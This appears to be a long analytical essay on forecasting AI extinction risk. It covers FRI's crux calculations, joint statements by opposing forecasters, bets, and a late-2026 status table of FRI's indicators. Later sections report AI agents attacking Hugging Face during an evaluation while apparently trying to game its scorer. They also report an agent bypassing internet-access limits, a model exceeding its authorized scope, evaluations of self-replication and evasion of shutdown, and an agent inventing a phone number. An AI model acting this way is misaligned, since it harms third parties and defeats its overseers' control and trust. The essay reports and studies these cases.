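Rosenberg and colleagues describe an almost perfect convergent crux between two imaginary people, one who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both agree that the risk is 90% if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030 and under 1% if it doesn't. Their only real disagreement is over the likelihood of the boom, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. The question of whether the boom will happen has 99.3% of the maximum VOD because they will end up with nearly the same forecast either way.

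No question in the exercise came close to that. FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and reported the median pair for each question. On the autonomous replication question, the median pair by percent of maximum was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Blake gave the crux a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.176 and 0.460, is 0.285, which converts to a probability of 22.17%.

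| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points | Logarithmic disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators reach that conclusion | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected, with a 22.17% chance of yes | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The logarithmic disagreement should fall from 0.493 to 0.466, a drop of about 5.35%. Even one of the strongest cruxes in the exercise would therefore close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair. Rosenberg and colleagues also expect the gap to fall by 1.22 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.48. They appear to have calculated this by applying the logarithmic percentage to the gap in points. The average gap that Blake and Yael should expect is slightly larger. It is the weighted average of 30.3 and 19.2, about 21.7 points, a reduction of only one point.

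The table also shows that Blake's view would hardly change. Yael would become less worried if 2030 passed without the evidence and more worried if it appeared, which would push the two almost eight points further apart.

The result depends heavily on whose probability goes into the calculation. By the averaging rule, Yael cannot expect her own forecast to fall on average, and Blake's barely changes either way. With Yael's 31.5% in place of the pooled figure, the expected gap is therefore still 22.7 points, and the logarithmic disagreement hardly changes. With Blake's 15%, the gap shrinks to about 20.9 points and the logarithmic disagreement falls by nearly 10%, because Blake in effect expects Yael to lower her forecast. The reported 5% is a compromise between Blake, the skeptic, who expects real convergence, and Yael, the concerned participant, who expects none.

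Pooling can also widen the expected gap, which makes the crux count as divergent. If the concerned person thinks a reassuring development is more likely than the skeptic does, the pooled probability of that development is lower than hers, so her average forecast comes out higher than her current one.

### How far to trust the numbers

All of these calculations depend on people knowing how they would react to an event that hasn't happened. Neither FRI report includes a track record for such forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues list conditional forecasts, very low probabilities, distant dates and very little time per question among the things that made their task unusually hard. They suggest checking whether forecasters update as they said they would when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Until someone does, VOI measures how people predict they would change their minds, and Kahneman's experience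 with his wife is a reason to be careful about such predictions.

The calculated "no" forecasts are also sensitive to small changes in the "yes" forecasts, especially when the crux is likely. Suppose someone's overall forecast is 20% and she gives a crux an 80% chance. If she says her forecast would be 22% after a "yes", her calculated forecast after a "no" is 12%. If she says 24% instead, it is 4%. A two-point change in a quick answer therefore changes the calculated forecast by eight points. Rounding causes a different problem for the skeptics. A skeptic who writes 0.1% for both the overall forecast and the "yes" case gets a VOI of exactly zero, even if with more thought the same person would have written 0.11% for the second.

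VOI also depends on how participants interpret the ambiguous phrase "if this happens". Most treated the event as a clue about what the future world would be like. Xander, a concerned participant, would have become less worried after a year of economic growth above 15%, because he took such growth to mean that extremely capable AI had arrived and humanity had survived the year. A high VOI is therefore not evidence that causing or preventing the event would change the risk.

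People may also imagine different events under the same description, a suggestion Rosenberg and colleagues credit to the forecaster Alex Lawsen. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may picture an AI defying powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture something harmless that meets the criteria on a technicality. James, a skeptic, made this point about the autonomous replication question, where he thought the answer for the three abilities might be "Yes, but only barely." If Blake and Yael had different events in mind, part of their measured disagreement is about what the question meant.

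FRI asked about each crux separately, so adding up the percentages would also be a mistake. Twenty cruxes that each close 5% of a gap could together close much less than all of it, because their information overlaps. A few cruxes could also close more of the gap together than the sum of their percentages, for example if two warning signs are alarming only in combination.

In *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objects that forecasting projects rarely show the model of the world behind their numbers. The critic thinks FRI's adversarial collaboration did this best but still can't use its cruxes to update a model of the world. VOI and VOD do have this weakness, because they identify which events would change someone's view and by how much, but not why. The reasons are in the written rationales, which were brief for the ten-minute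 questions.

FRI tested how much the VOI rankings depended on chance by drawing many new groups of eleven from the original eleven, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the medians each time. Among the concerned participants, the question about economic growth before 2070 ranked above almost every other question in every redrawn group, and one about respected alignment researchers changing their minds did nearly as well. The order below those two was much noisier, and two questions near the bottom of the list did about as well as many others in the redrawn groups. The skeptics' top question, about superforecasters changing their minds, ranked above any given alternative only about 75% of the time, and much of the rest of their ranking was noise.

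Redrawing shows what might have happened with other people like these participants. It can't correct for how FRI chose them, or for careless answers that the same people might not repeat. Comparing the two versions of the autonomous replication question gives a rough check for careless answers. For the median pair, the question would remove 5.69% of the disagreement in the flash version and 5.35% in the hour-long one. Its value to the median concerned participant also changed little, from 1.74% to 1.35% of the maximum, but its value to the median skeptic rose eighteenfold, from 0.05% to 0.90%.

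## Joint statements by named opponents

Blake and Yael are aliases, so in 2030 nobody outside FRI will be able to ask them whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. Other opponents have argued under their own names in joint articles, published debates and bets. They mostly disagree about how fast AI will advance and how much it will change the economy, and they rarely give a probability of extinction. The speed of AI progress still matters to the dispute over risk, as the 2023 groups' very different timelines showed.

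### Two forecasts from April 2025

Two long AI forecasts published in April 2025 had many more readers than their authors expected. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario in which progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field.

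*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect gradual change over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly and AI needs real-world feedback to get better at real-world work.

The two sides first argued in separate publications. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would spread slowly in high-consequence tasks. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* with the example of the chatbot Grok. An untested update had led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and rant for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and afterwards millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. The episode shows that a company can be reckless with AI and keep its users, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly AI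 will spread in work where a mistake can kill someone or bring in a regulator.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Two months later, they and their opponents published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), on the blog of the magazine *Asterisk*.

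The article grew out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini wrote a first draft of the article, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

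### What the two sides agree on

The authors agree on eleven statements, and the first five are predictions. Several refer to "strong AGI", which the authors define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning new tasks and working alone, but faster and more cheaply.

| Shared prediction | Date | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | None | The *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
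| Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon | Within a decade | The *AI 2027* authors think this more likely than not; Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it |
| AI may beat the best humans on every capability benchmark cited in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 reports | "Possible" by 2027 or 2028 | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still be unreliable at chores such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors expect a fix probably within ten years; Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
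| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | None | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |

The other six statements concern policy. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep AI from autonomously controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons, require developers to disclose their safety measures, and have governments build the expertise to follow the industry. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that very rapid AI progress made secretly inside a company would be dangerous. A policymaker could act on most of these points without deciding which side is right about the 2030s.

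The wording of the predictions makes them less useful as tests. If some benchmarks are still unbeaten in 2028, that won't disprove a prediction that beating them was "possible". Similarly, the authors say only that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book flights at the end of 2029.

The two sides also make a riskier prediction that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that early in that year people will still do most jobs and AI will not independently discover new science. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* "only barely" agree with this. Since April 2025, their median dates for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, from 2031 to 2033 for Larsen and from 2031 to 2035 for Lifland. They attribute the later dates to events since then and to improvements in their forecasting model. Narayanan and Kapoor give no median, but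 they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Neither side gave up its long-run view. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kalish describes a live debate in which Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slow path was plausible but still thought it much more likely that a fast AI "remote worker" would arrive in the near future.

### What would change their minds

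Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. That is a real concession, but strong AGI would arrive too late to serve as a warning. A footnote gives an earlier sign, quoting them as accepting that their "whole thesis might be wrong" and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

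The footnote doesn't specify what would count as achieving this, or how much it would raise the probability that they are wrong. They also argue that obstacles outside the laboratory would prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence, so they could watch a company automate its research and still expect slow change. In the article, the *AI 2027* authors name no observation that would move them toward the other side, though their later median dates show that they do update.

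A reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view. As an example, the reader asked whether the *AI 2027* authors would still expect an explosion if, by 2027, AI does 60–70% of the work of AI research, including coding and debugging, while people still supply the hypotheses and direction. This question is closer to a usable crux than anything in the article itself, because it has a date and a rough threshold, and the two sides might well answer it differently.

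The best convergent crux is an early event that both sides would interpret in the same way but consider unequally likely. The CSET workshop found almost the opposite. In its report, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways in which the automation of AI research could go:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold. Faster progress overcomes each obstacle in turn.
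- **Fizzle:** automation continues, but each round of research yields too little to power the next, and AI's abilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** the parts of the work that AI cannot do limit the whole. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would still cap the speed-up at tenfold.
- **Expanding pie:** people keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work, which AI cannot yet do.

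A growing share of automated work is compatible with all four, at least early on. Someone who expects slow progress can say that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. When a model struggles with something simple, such as using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can say that the software around the model is poor and that better tools will fix the problem. Kahneman's adversaries needed a few minutes after a bad result to find an excuse, but these explanations are available before any result comes in. Toner and colleagues, who include Larsen, conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance.

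Participants still wanted better data, and some of the proposed indicators would distinguish between the four stories. One is whether human researchers keep moving into new kinds of hard-to-automate work, which would support the expanding pie story. Another is how quickly AI climbs a "ladder" from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and finally setting research strategy. The workshop's organizers knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. A third is how much computing power companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI. Much of this information can come only from the companies, and the proposals don't specify a level at which either side should concede.

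### A debate about explosive growth

An earlier pair of opponents got closer to a shared crux. In *The Great Inflection?* (June 2023), also in *Asterisk*, Matt Clancy, then an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, then at MIT and Epoch, debated whether advanced AI would make the economy grow explosively. Clancy took the skeptic's role. They wrote the debate in a shared document over a few months, as Clancy explains in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*

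Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's average yearly rate for at least a decade. For income per person, that means about 20% a year instead of 2%. Assuming AI can do most or all of the tasks people now do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

Clancy relied on a model in which inventing new technology requires many different tasks, all of them essential. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which then get 1% more labor. If invention also becomes 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators without visibly speeding up growth.

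Besiroglu replied that AI differs from earlier machines because anyone with money for chips can add more digital workers. Even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated, he argued, automating the rest could raise output ten- or a hundredfold, so growth would stay ordinary only if that automation took about a century. Clancy answered with a long list of small obstacles, such as crops that need time to grow, medical trials, professional licenses and audiences who want human performers. He thought that no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but that together they probably would.

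Partway through, Clancy said that explosive growth would require either much faster automation or machines that can do everything. Besiroglu agreed that it most likely would. Both now thought the outcome depended largely on whether automation would accelerate, which was close to a double crux. Economists could try to measure any acceleration well before growth reached 20%, but the two never agreed on a measure or a threshold.

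Their estimates hardly changed. Besiroglu ended by calling anything between 25% and 75% a balanced estimate, a range that includes his own figure and excludes Clancy's. Clancy said he distrusted "the tools of pure reason" for predicting a world unlike any in the data. He connected this to his doubts about AI, because if intelligence is of limited use in predicting such a world, a much more intelligent machine may also achieve less than people expect. Their debate about economics thus involved one of the deeper differences that FRI suspected lay behind the dispute over extinction.

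Clancy proposed that they meet again once income per person has tripled. Tripling would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and six at 20%, so how long it takes will largely settle their argument, provided the AI they were imagining exists by then.

### Bets

Bets force opponents to write down conditions that a third party can apply. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

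At those odds, Brundage should expect to lose money unless he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20 ÷ 22), so taking the bet implies that he is very confident. Marcus's beliefs are much harder to infer, since anyone who put Brundage's chance at 90% or less could have taken Marcus's side. After 54 forecasters had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

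Some bettors avoid the need for judges by using figures anyone can check. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people define a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three events: OpenAI's yearly revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion. But these figures measure business performance, which is only distantly related to the dangers of AI.

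Besiroglu, who argued for explosive growth against Clancy, had earlier bet against people who expected human-level AI soon. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* includes tasks as specific as unloading a dishwasser in less than 120% of the time a person takes, without breaking anything. The offer allowed for a series of two-year contracts, because a distant payout gives people little reason to be careful today. Shorter contracts don't help with bets on extinction, since nobody could collect. Bettors have to use substitutes such as AI's abilities, and the loser can pay without changing their mind about the risk.

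### A test by researchers who expect different things

The two sides said in their joint article that they were continuing to work together on measurements that would distinguish their two futures. Existing benchmarks can't do that if both sides expect AI to beat them. Kapoor and Narayanan are also part of CRUX, a project that instead tests AI on long, messy, real-world tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues write in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that CRUX's 17 founding members have "a range of expectations about the future of AI". In CRUX's first test, an AI agent got a simple app into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, though it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

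A later CRUX test concerns the automation of AI research, the point on which the joint article's coauthors differ most. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results.

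The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests and then responded to criticism by adding caveats. Most of the same failures recurred when the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

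CRUX has some features of an adversarial collaboration. Twelve collaborators made predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, with individual answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Nine of eleven wrongly expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix.

It falls short in other respects. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Nobody who wrote *AI 2027* took part. Two of the twelve forecasters also helped to grade one of the papers, so they were partly predicting their own verdict. The team invites adversarial collaborations for its follow-up studies.

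The survey also did not ask what an accepted paper would imply about self-improvement, so each camp can reconcile the result with its existing view. The Amdahl's law argument predicts good engineering with poor judgment, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that judgment will come next. Eleven of the twelve had said beforehand that better software around the model would, or might, fix a failure. Kirgis and colleagues accept that companies may be able to speed up AI research without automating open-ended work of this kind.

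### Names or numbers

Publishing under one's own name lets others follow up. Anyone can see that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to 2030 and ask him why. But people publicly identified with a position also have a reason to defend it. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their framework into a book planned for 2027, and their opponents are known for the scenario "AI 2027". A joint text also encourages vague words like "possible", because every signatory must accept every sentence.

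The aliases in the 2023 exercise made it easier for participants to be candid. One skeptic admitted to changing a forecast for hardly any reason, which an expert might have hesitated to do under their own name. FRI also collected a separate forecast from each person, so opponents didn't have to agree on wording. However, outsiders can check forecasts only by group or alias, though FRI presumably knows who the participants are and could question them again.

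Experts can publish probabilities under their own names, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, have done. CRUX could do the same. Its paper names the people who answered the survey but reports their answers only as totals, so a reader can't tell who gave 95%. The joint article has a larger omission. It doesn't give each author's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if AI research becomes largely automated by some date, and how likely if it doesn't. The anonymous participants in 2023 answered questions of that form dozens of times.

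## How the agreed indicators stand in late 2026

The 2023 participants tied their forecasts to written conditions that anyone can compare with later events. The appendix to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* contains 37 questions, 33 ten-minute ones and four hour-long ones. Three of the hour-long questions are revisions of ten-minute questions. Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of the questions to resolve in 2030, so the statuses below are unofficial readings of FRI's wording.

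A little under half of the period has passed. Most of the questions are about whether something will happen by 2030, so they can resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until the period ends. "Not met so far" means that no qualifying event is widely known, and several of those entries are based only on an absence of reports.

| What the question requires | Unofficial reading, October 2026 |
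|---|---|
| **Apparently met** | |
| A developer tries to disable its own AI system, which cost at least $10 million, after "power-seeking behavior" | OpenAI's responses to its agents' behavior fit the words, but a skeptic can contest them |
| **Disputed** | |
| AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem | Depends on a claim by OpenAI |
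| AI reliably writes bug-free code of over 10,000 lines | Depends on "reliably" and "bug-free" |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing convergent instrumental subgoals | Depends on what counts |
| A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | Signs of deception, but "sustained" is open |
| **Not met so far** | |
| Evaluators conclude that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation (two versions) | No evaluator has confirmed all three |
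| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | No known event |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger (two versions) | No known event |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Spending is rising fast |
| The US requires testing before deployment | Voluntary commitments only |
| The US adopts four, or five, of 12 policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (two versions) | No sign of so many |
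| An enforced international pause of at least six months | None |
| A US–China AI safety organization with a $20 million budget | Talks only |
| A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | None |
| A useful language model that provably never describes violence | None known |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | None known |
| The computing power needed for leading results falls a hundredfold in a month | None known |
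| Five AI-written review articles in good journals, and five AI-written apps in Apple's top ten | None known |
| One of the top four AI labs is in a non-democracy | US companies still lead |
| AI autonomously sways a democratic election | None known |
| AI is behind half of the ten costliest cyberattacks, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | Not known to have happened |
| A robot run by AI assembles a complicated model car | None known |
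| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan | None |
| Two major powers officially at war for a year | None |
| **Too early** | |
| AI forecasts better than ten superforecasters | Needs a contest in 2030 |
| US growth averages 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | Needs the full period |
| World output rises 15% above its previous peak in one year | Runs to 2070 |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI risk at 5% or more | Needs a survey in 2030 |
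| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimates have halved | Open until 2030 |
| Twenty superforecasters give a 90% median chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Needs a panel |
| Technology and communications exceed 70% of the S&P 500 | Fixed to January 1, 2030 |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the most important problem | Needs a poll in 2030 |
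| Democrats and Republicans differ twofold on AI as a priority | Needs a poll in 2030 |
| Forty of 100 scientists agree that most intelligent agents would seek unbounded resources or self-preservation | Needs a panel in 2030 |

### Autonomous replication

The autonomous replication question was one of the strongest cruxes in the exercise, and FRI defined it in unusual detail. By December 31, 2030, METR or a project with similar objectives must conclude that the most advanced AI models can do three things:

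1. make detailed plans for duplicating themselves that they could carry out without direct human help
2. obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need
3. resist attempts to shut them down when they are operating outside a controlled environment.

The evaluator must see these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it, but may decide for itself what counts as effective.

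The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a benchmark called *RepliBench* that covers much of this. It divides replication into obtaining resources, copying the trained model out of its developer's systems, installing it on other computers, and keeping it running there. *RepliBench* tested five leading models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks. For example, they could start copies on rented cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running.

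Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on these evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", and it had no evidence yet of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. FRI's question concerns ability, so the doubt about real-world success matters here, but the lack of evidence of spontaneous attempts doesn't. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the improvements appear only in "controlled, simplified environments", which are not the realistic tests FRI requires.

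Even a perfect score on RepliBench would leave room for argument about whether a model can replicate itself. UK AISI explains that the benchmark tests the component tasks one at a time, often with simulated versions of outside services, so a model that passes them all might still fail to put them together. Failure is much stronger evidence, because a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate.

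METR, the evaluator FRI named, has come closer to answering the question. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

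| Ability FRI requires | AISI's evidence | METR's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for replication | Models complete many of the steps in simplified tests | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment |
| Acquiring resources | Models can rent computers in tests but have trouble with identity checks | Agents in the assessment were already working inside the companies |
| Evading deactivation | Models struggle to keep copies running | Agents could not make a deployment highly robust |

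The third ability is the clearest gap. METR expected robustness to "increase substantially in the coming months" and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, so the gap may not last until 2030. METR also relies on the cooperation of the companies, which could withdraw from the pilot without anyone announcing it. It admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither solid nor central. That matters because the question depends on what an evaluator is willing to conclude in public.

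Under FRI's rules, a panel of experts works out what the majority believes when evaluators disagree. A panel that met today would very probably say "no", although other researchers' work could be cited for a "yes". The website AI Democratic Governance cites work from Fudan University to claim that 11 of 32 AI systems can already replicate themselves, but the same page quotes METR's August 2025 judgment that GPT-5 was "unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk via rogue replication". Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models, also measured self-replication, but the blog Live in the Future points out that the researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them easy conditions.

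METR may also stop asking the question in this form. It introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, according to its *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary of that post, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR is giving less priority to a specific threshold for replication and more to general autonomy. If other evaluators do the same, FRI's question could resolve "no" because nobody tested for the three abilities, even if models had them. Concerned participants expected to find a "no" reassuring because years would have passed without these abilities becoming apparent, but a "no" that came from a lack of testing would not justify that reassurance.

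The third condition, which the LessWrong reader thought much harder than the rest, can mean two very different things. It might require only that an AI keep redundant copies with several cloud companies, so that when someone deletes one copy the others start a replacement. Or it might require the AI to get into secured private computing clusters and operate there, which is the version the reader found so hard. An evaluator could accept the easier version and announce a "yes", while a skeptic who had the harder version in mind would see nothing new.

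### Power-seeking shutdown

For this question to resolve yes, developers must try "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $10 million, after it has displayed "power-seeking behavior". They may act voluntarily or because a regulator compels them. FRI listed seven kinds of act that count as power-seeking, and one instance is enough. The list includes autonomous hacking, autonomously requisitioning a large amount of computing power, and autonomously trying to get around developers' efforts to curtail the system. The median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 5%, and the median concerned participant put it at 30%.

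In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was serious enough that METR's president testified about it to a US Senate subcommittee, in Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. OpenAI took four steps over the following months that might count as a shutdown:

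- On July 20 it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.
- In August it said that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.
- In September an agent in a training run got around a limit on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India described this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.
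- Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the weakest candidate. OpenAI kept the model from the public, which is different from disabling it, and a model can exceed its authorized scope without doing anything on FRI's list. The August pause is only a slightly stronger candidate, because a company can stop training a model and leave existing copies running.

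OpenAI's July and September responses appear to satisfy a literal reading of the question. The list includes hacking and circumventing a developer's restrictions. In both cases OpenAI stopped the agents or the run, and in September it also suspended tool use by its most capable models, which can do little in the outside world without tools. Frontier models cost far more than $10 million.

A skeptic could still object to three of the words. The first is "system", because OpenAI stopped particular agents and a particular run, not the underlying models. The second is "disable", because FRI didn't say whether a temporary suspension counts. The third is "autonomously", because OpenAI had put the July agents in an evaluation of hacking, so they were doing the kind of thing they had been asked to do, but to a target nobody had authorized. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the episode (August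 2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which many people would sooner call cheating on a test than a bid for power.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents evaded containment, but calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. FRI's list partly avoids this dispute, since a judge only has to decide what the system did, not what it wanted. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to the training run. The exact trigger matters less under FRI's wording, which required only that the shutdown come *after* the behavior, not that the behavior be the reason for it.

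That makes a "yes" easier to reach but less informative. The concerned participants can fairly say that they gave this event six times the skeptics' probability and that it happened. The skeptics can as fairly reply that they had imagined a dangerous machine that its makers had to destroy, and that a company stopping a test when the system misbehaves and fixing the problem is the kind of human response they expected all along.

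The July incident doesn't settle the replication question either. OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents with the attack, which is troubling evidence about detection, but METR would need to see agents survive a deliberate attempt to stop them.

### AI forecasting skill

FRI wrote a much more precise question about forecasting. The answer is "yes" if an AI system beats the median forecast of a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The AI and the team would answer the same 100 questions, half on topics with long data series, such as the price of oil, and half on topics without them, such as the winner of a close mayoral race in a small town. FRI would compare their Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores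 0.04.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) already runs a similar comparison called ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model in their sample, GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, and FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

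The top system, from the company Cassi AI, uses one group of models to search for information and make forecasts, and another model to analyze their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on "market questions", which FRI takes from prediction platforms. FRI's test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so there is no good evidence that they differ, though this doesn't show that they are equal. FRI says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

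Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objects that FRI collected the human forecasts once, in July 2024, from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. AI systems have kept improving since then but are still compared with those forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and the company cites experiments in which teams beat individuals. It also thinks many market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are really data questions.

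Good Judgment's most serious objection is that an AI system could do well on ForecastBench by copying market prices. The benchmark shows forecasters the current price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions.

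The copying charge applies to both sides. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price it was shown would score 70.93 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, so both apparently improved on the price. But the superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus could not show that anyone beat it, including Cassi and the superforecasters.

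Dominus also explains why the human score keeps changing. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, yet their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale changed. The AI systems and the humans have never answered the same questions, so FRI adjusts for difficulty to compare them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who pointed out that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

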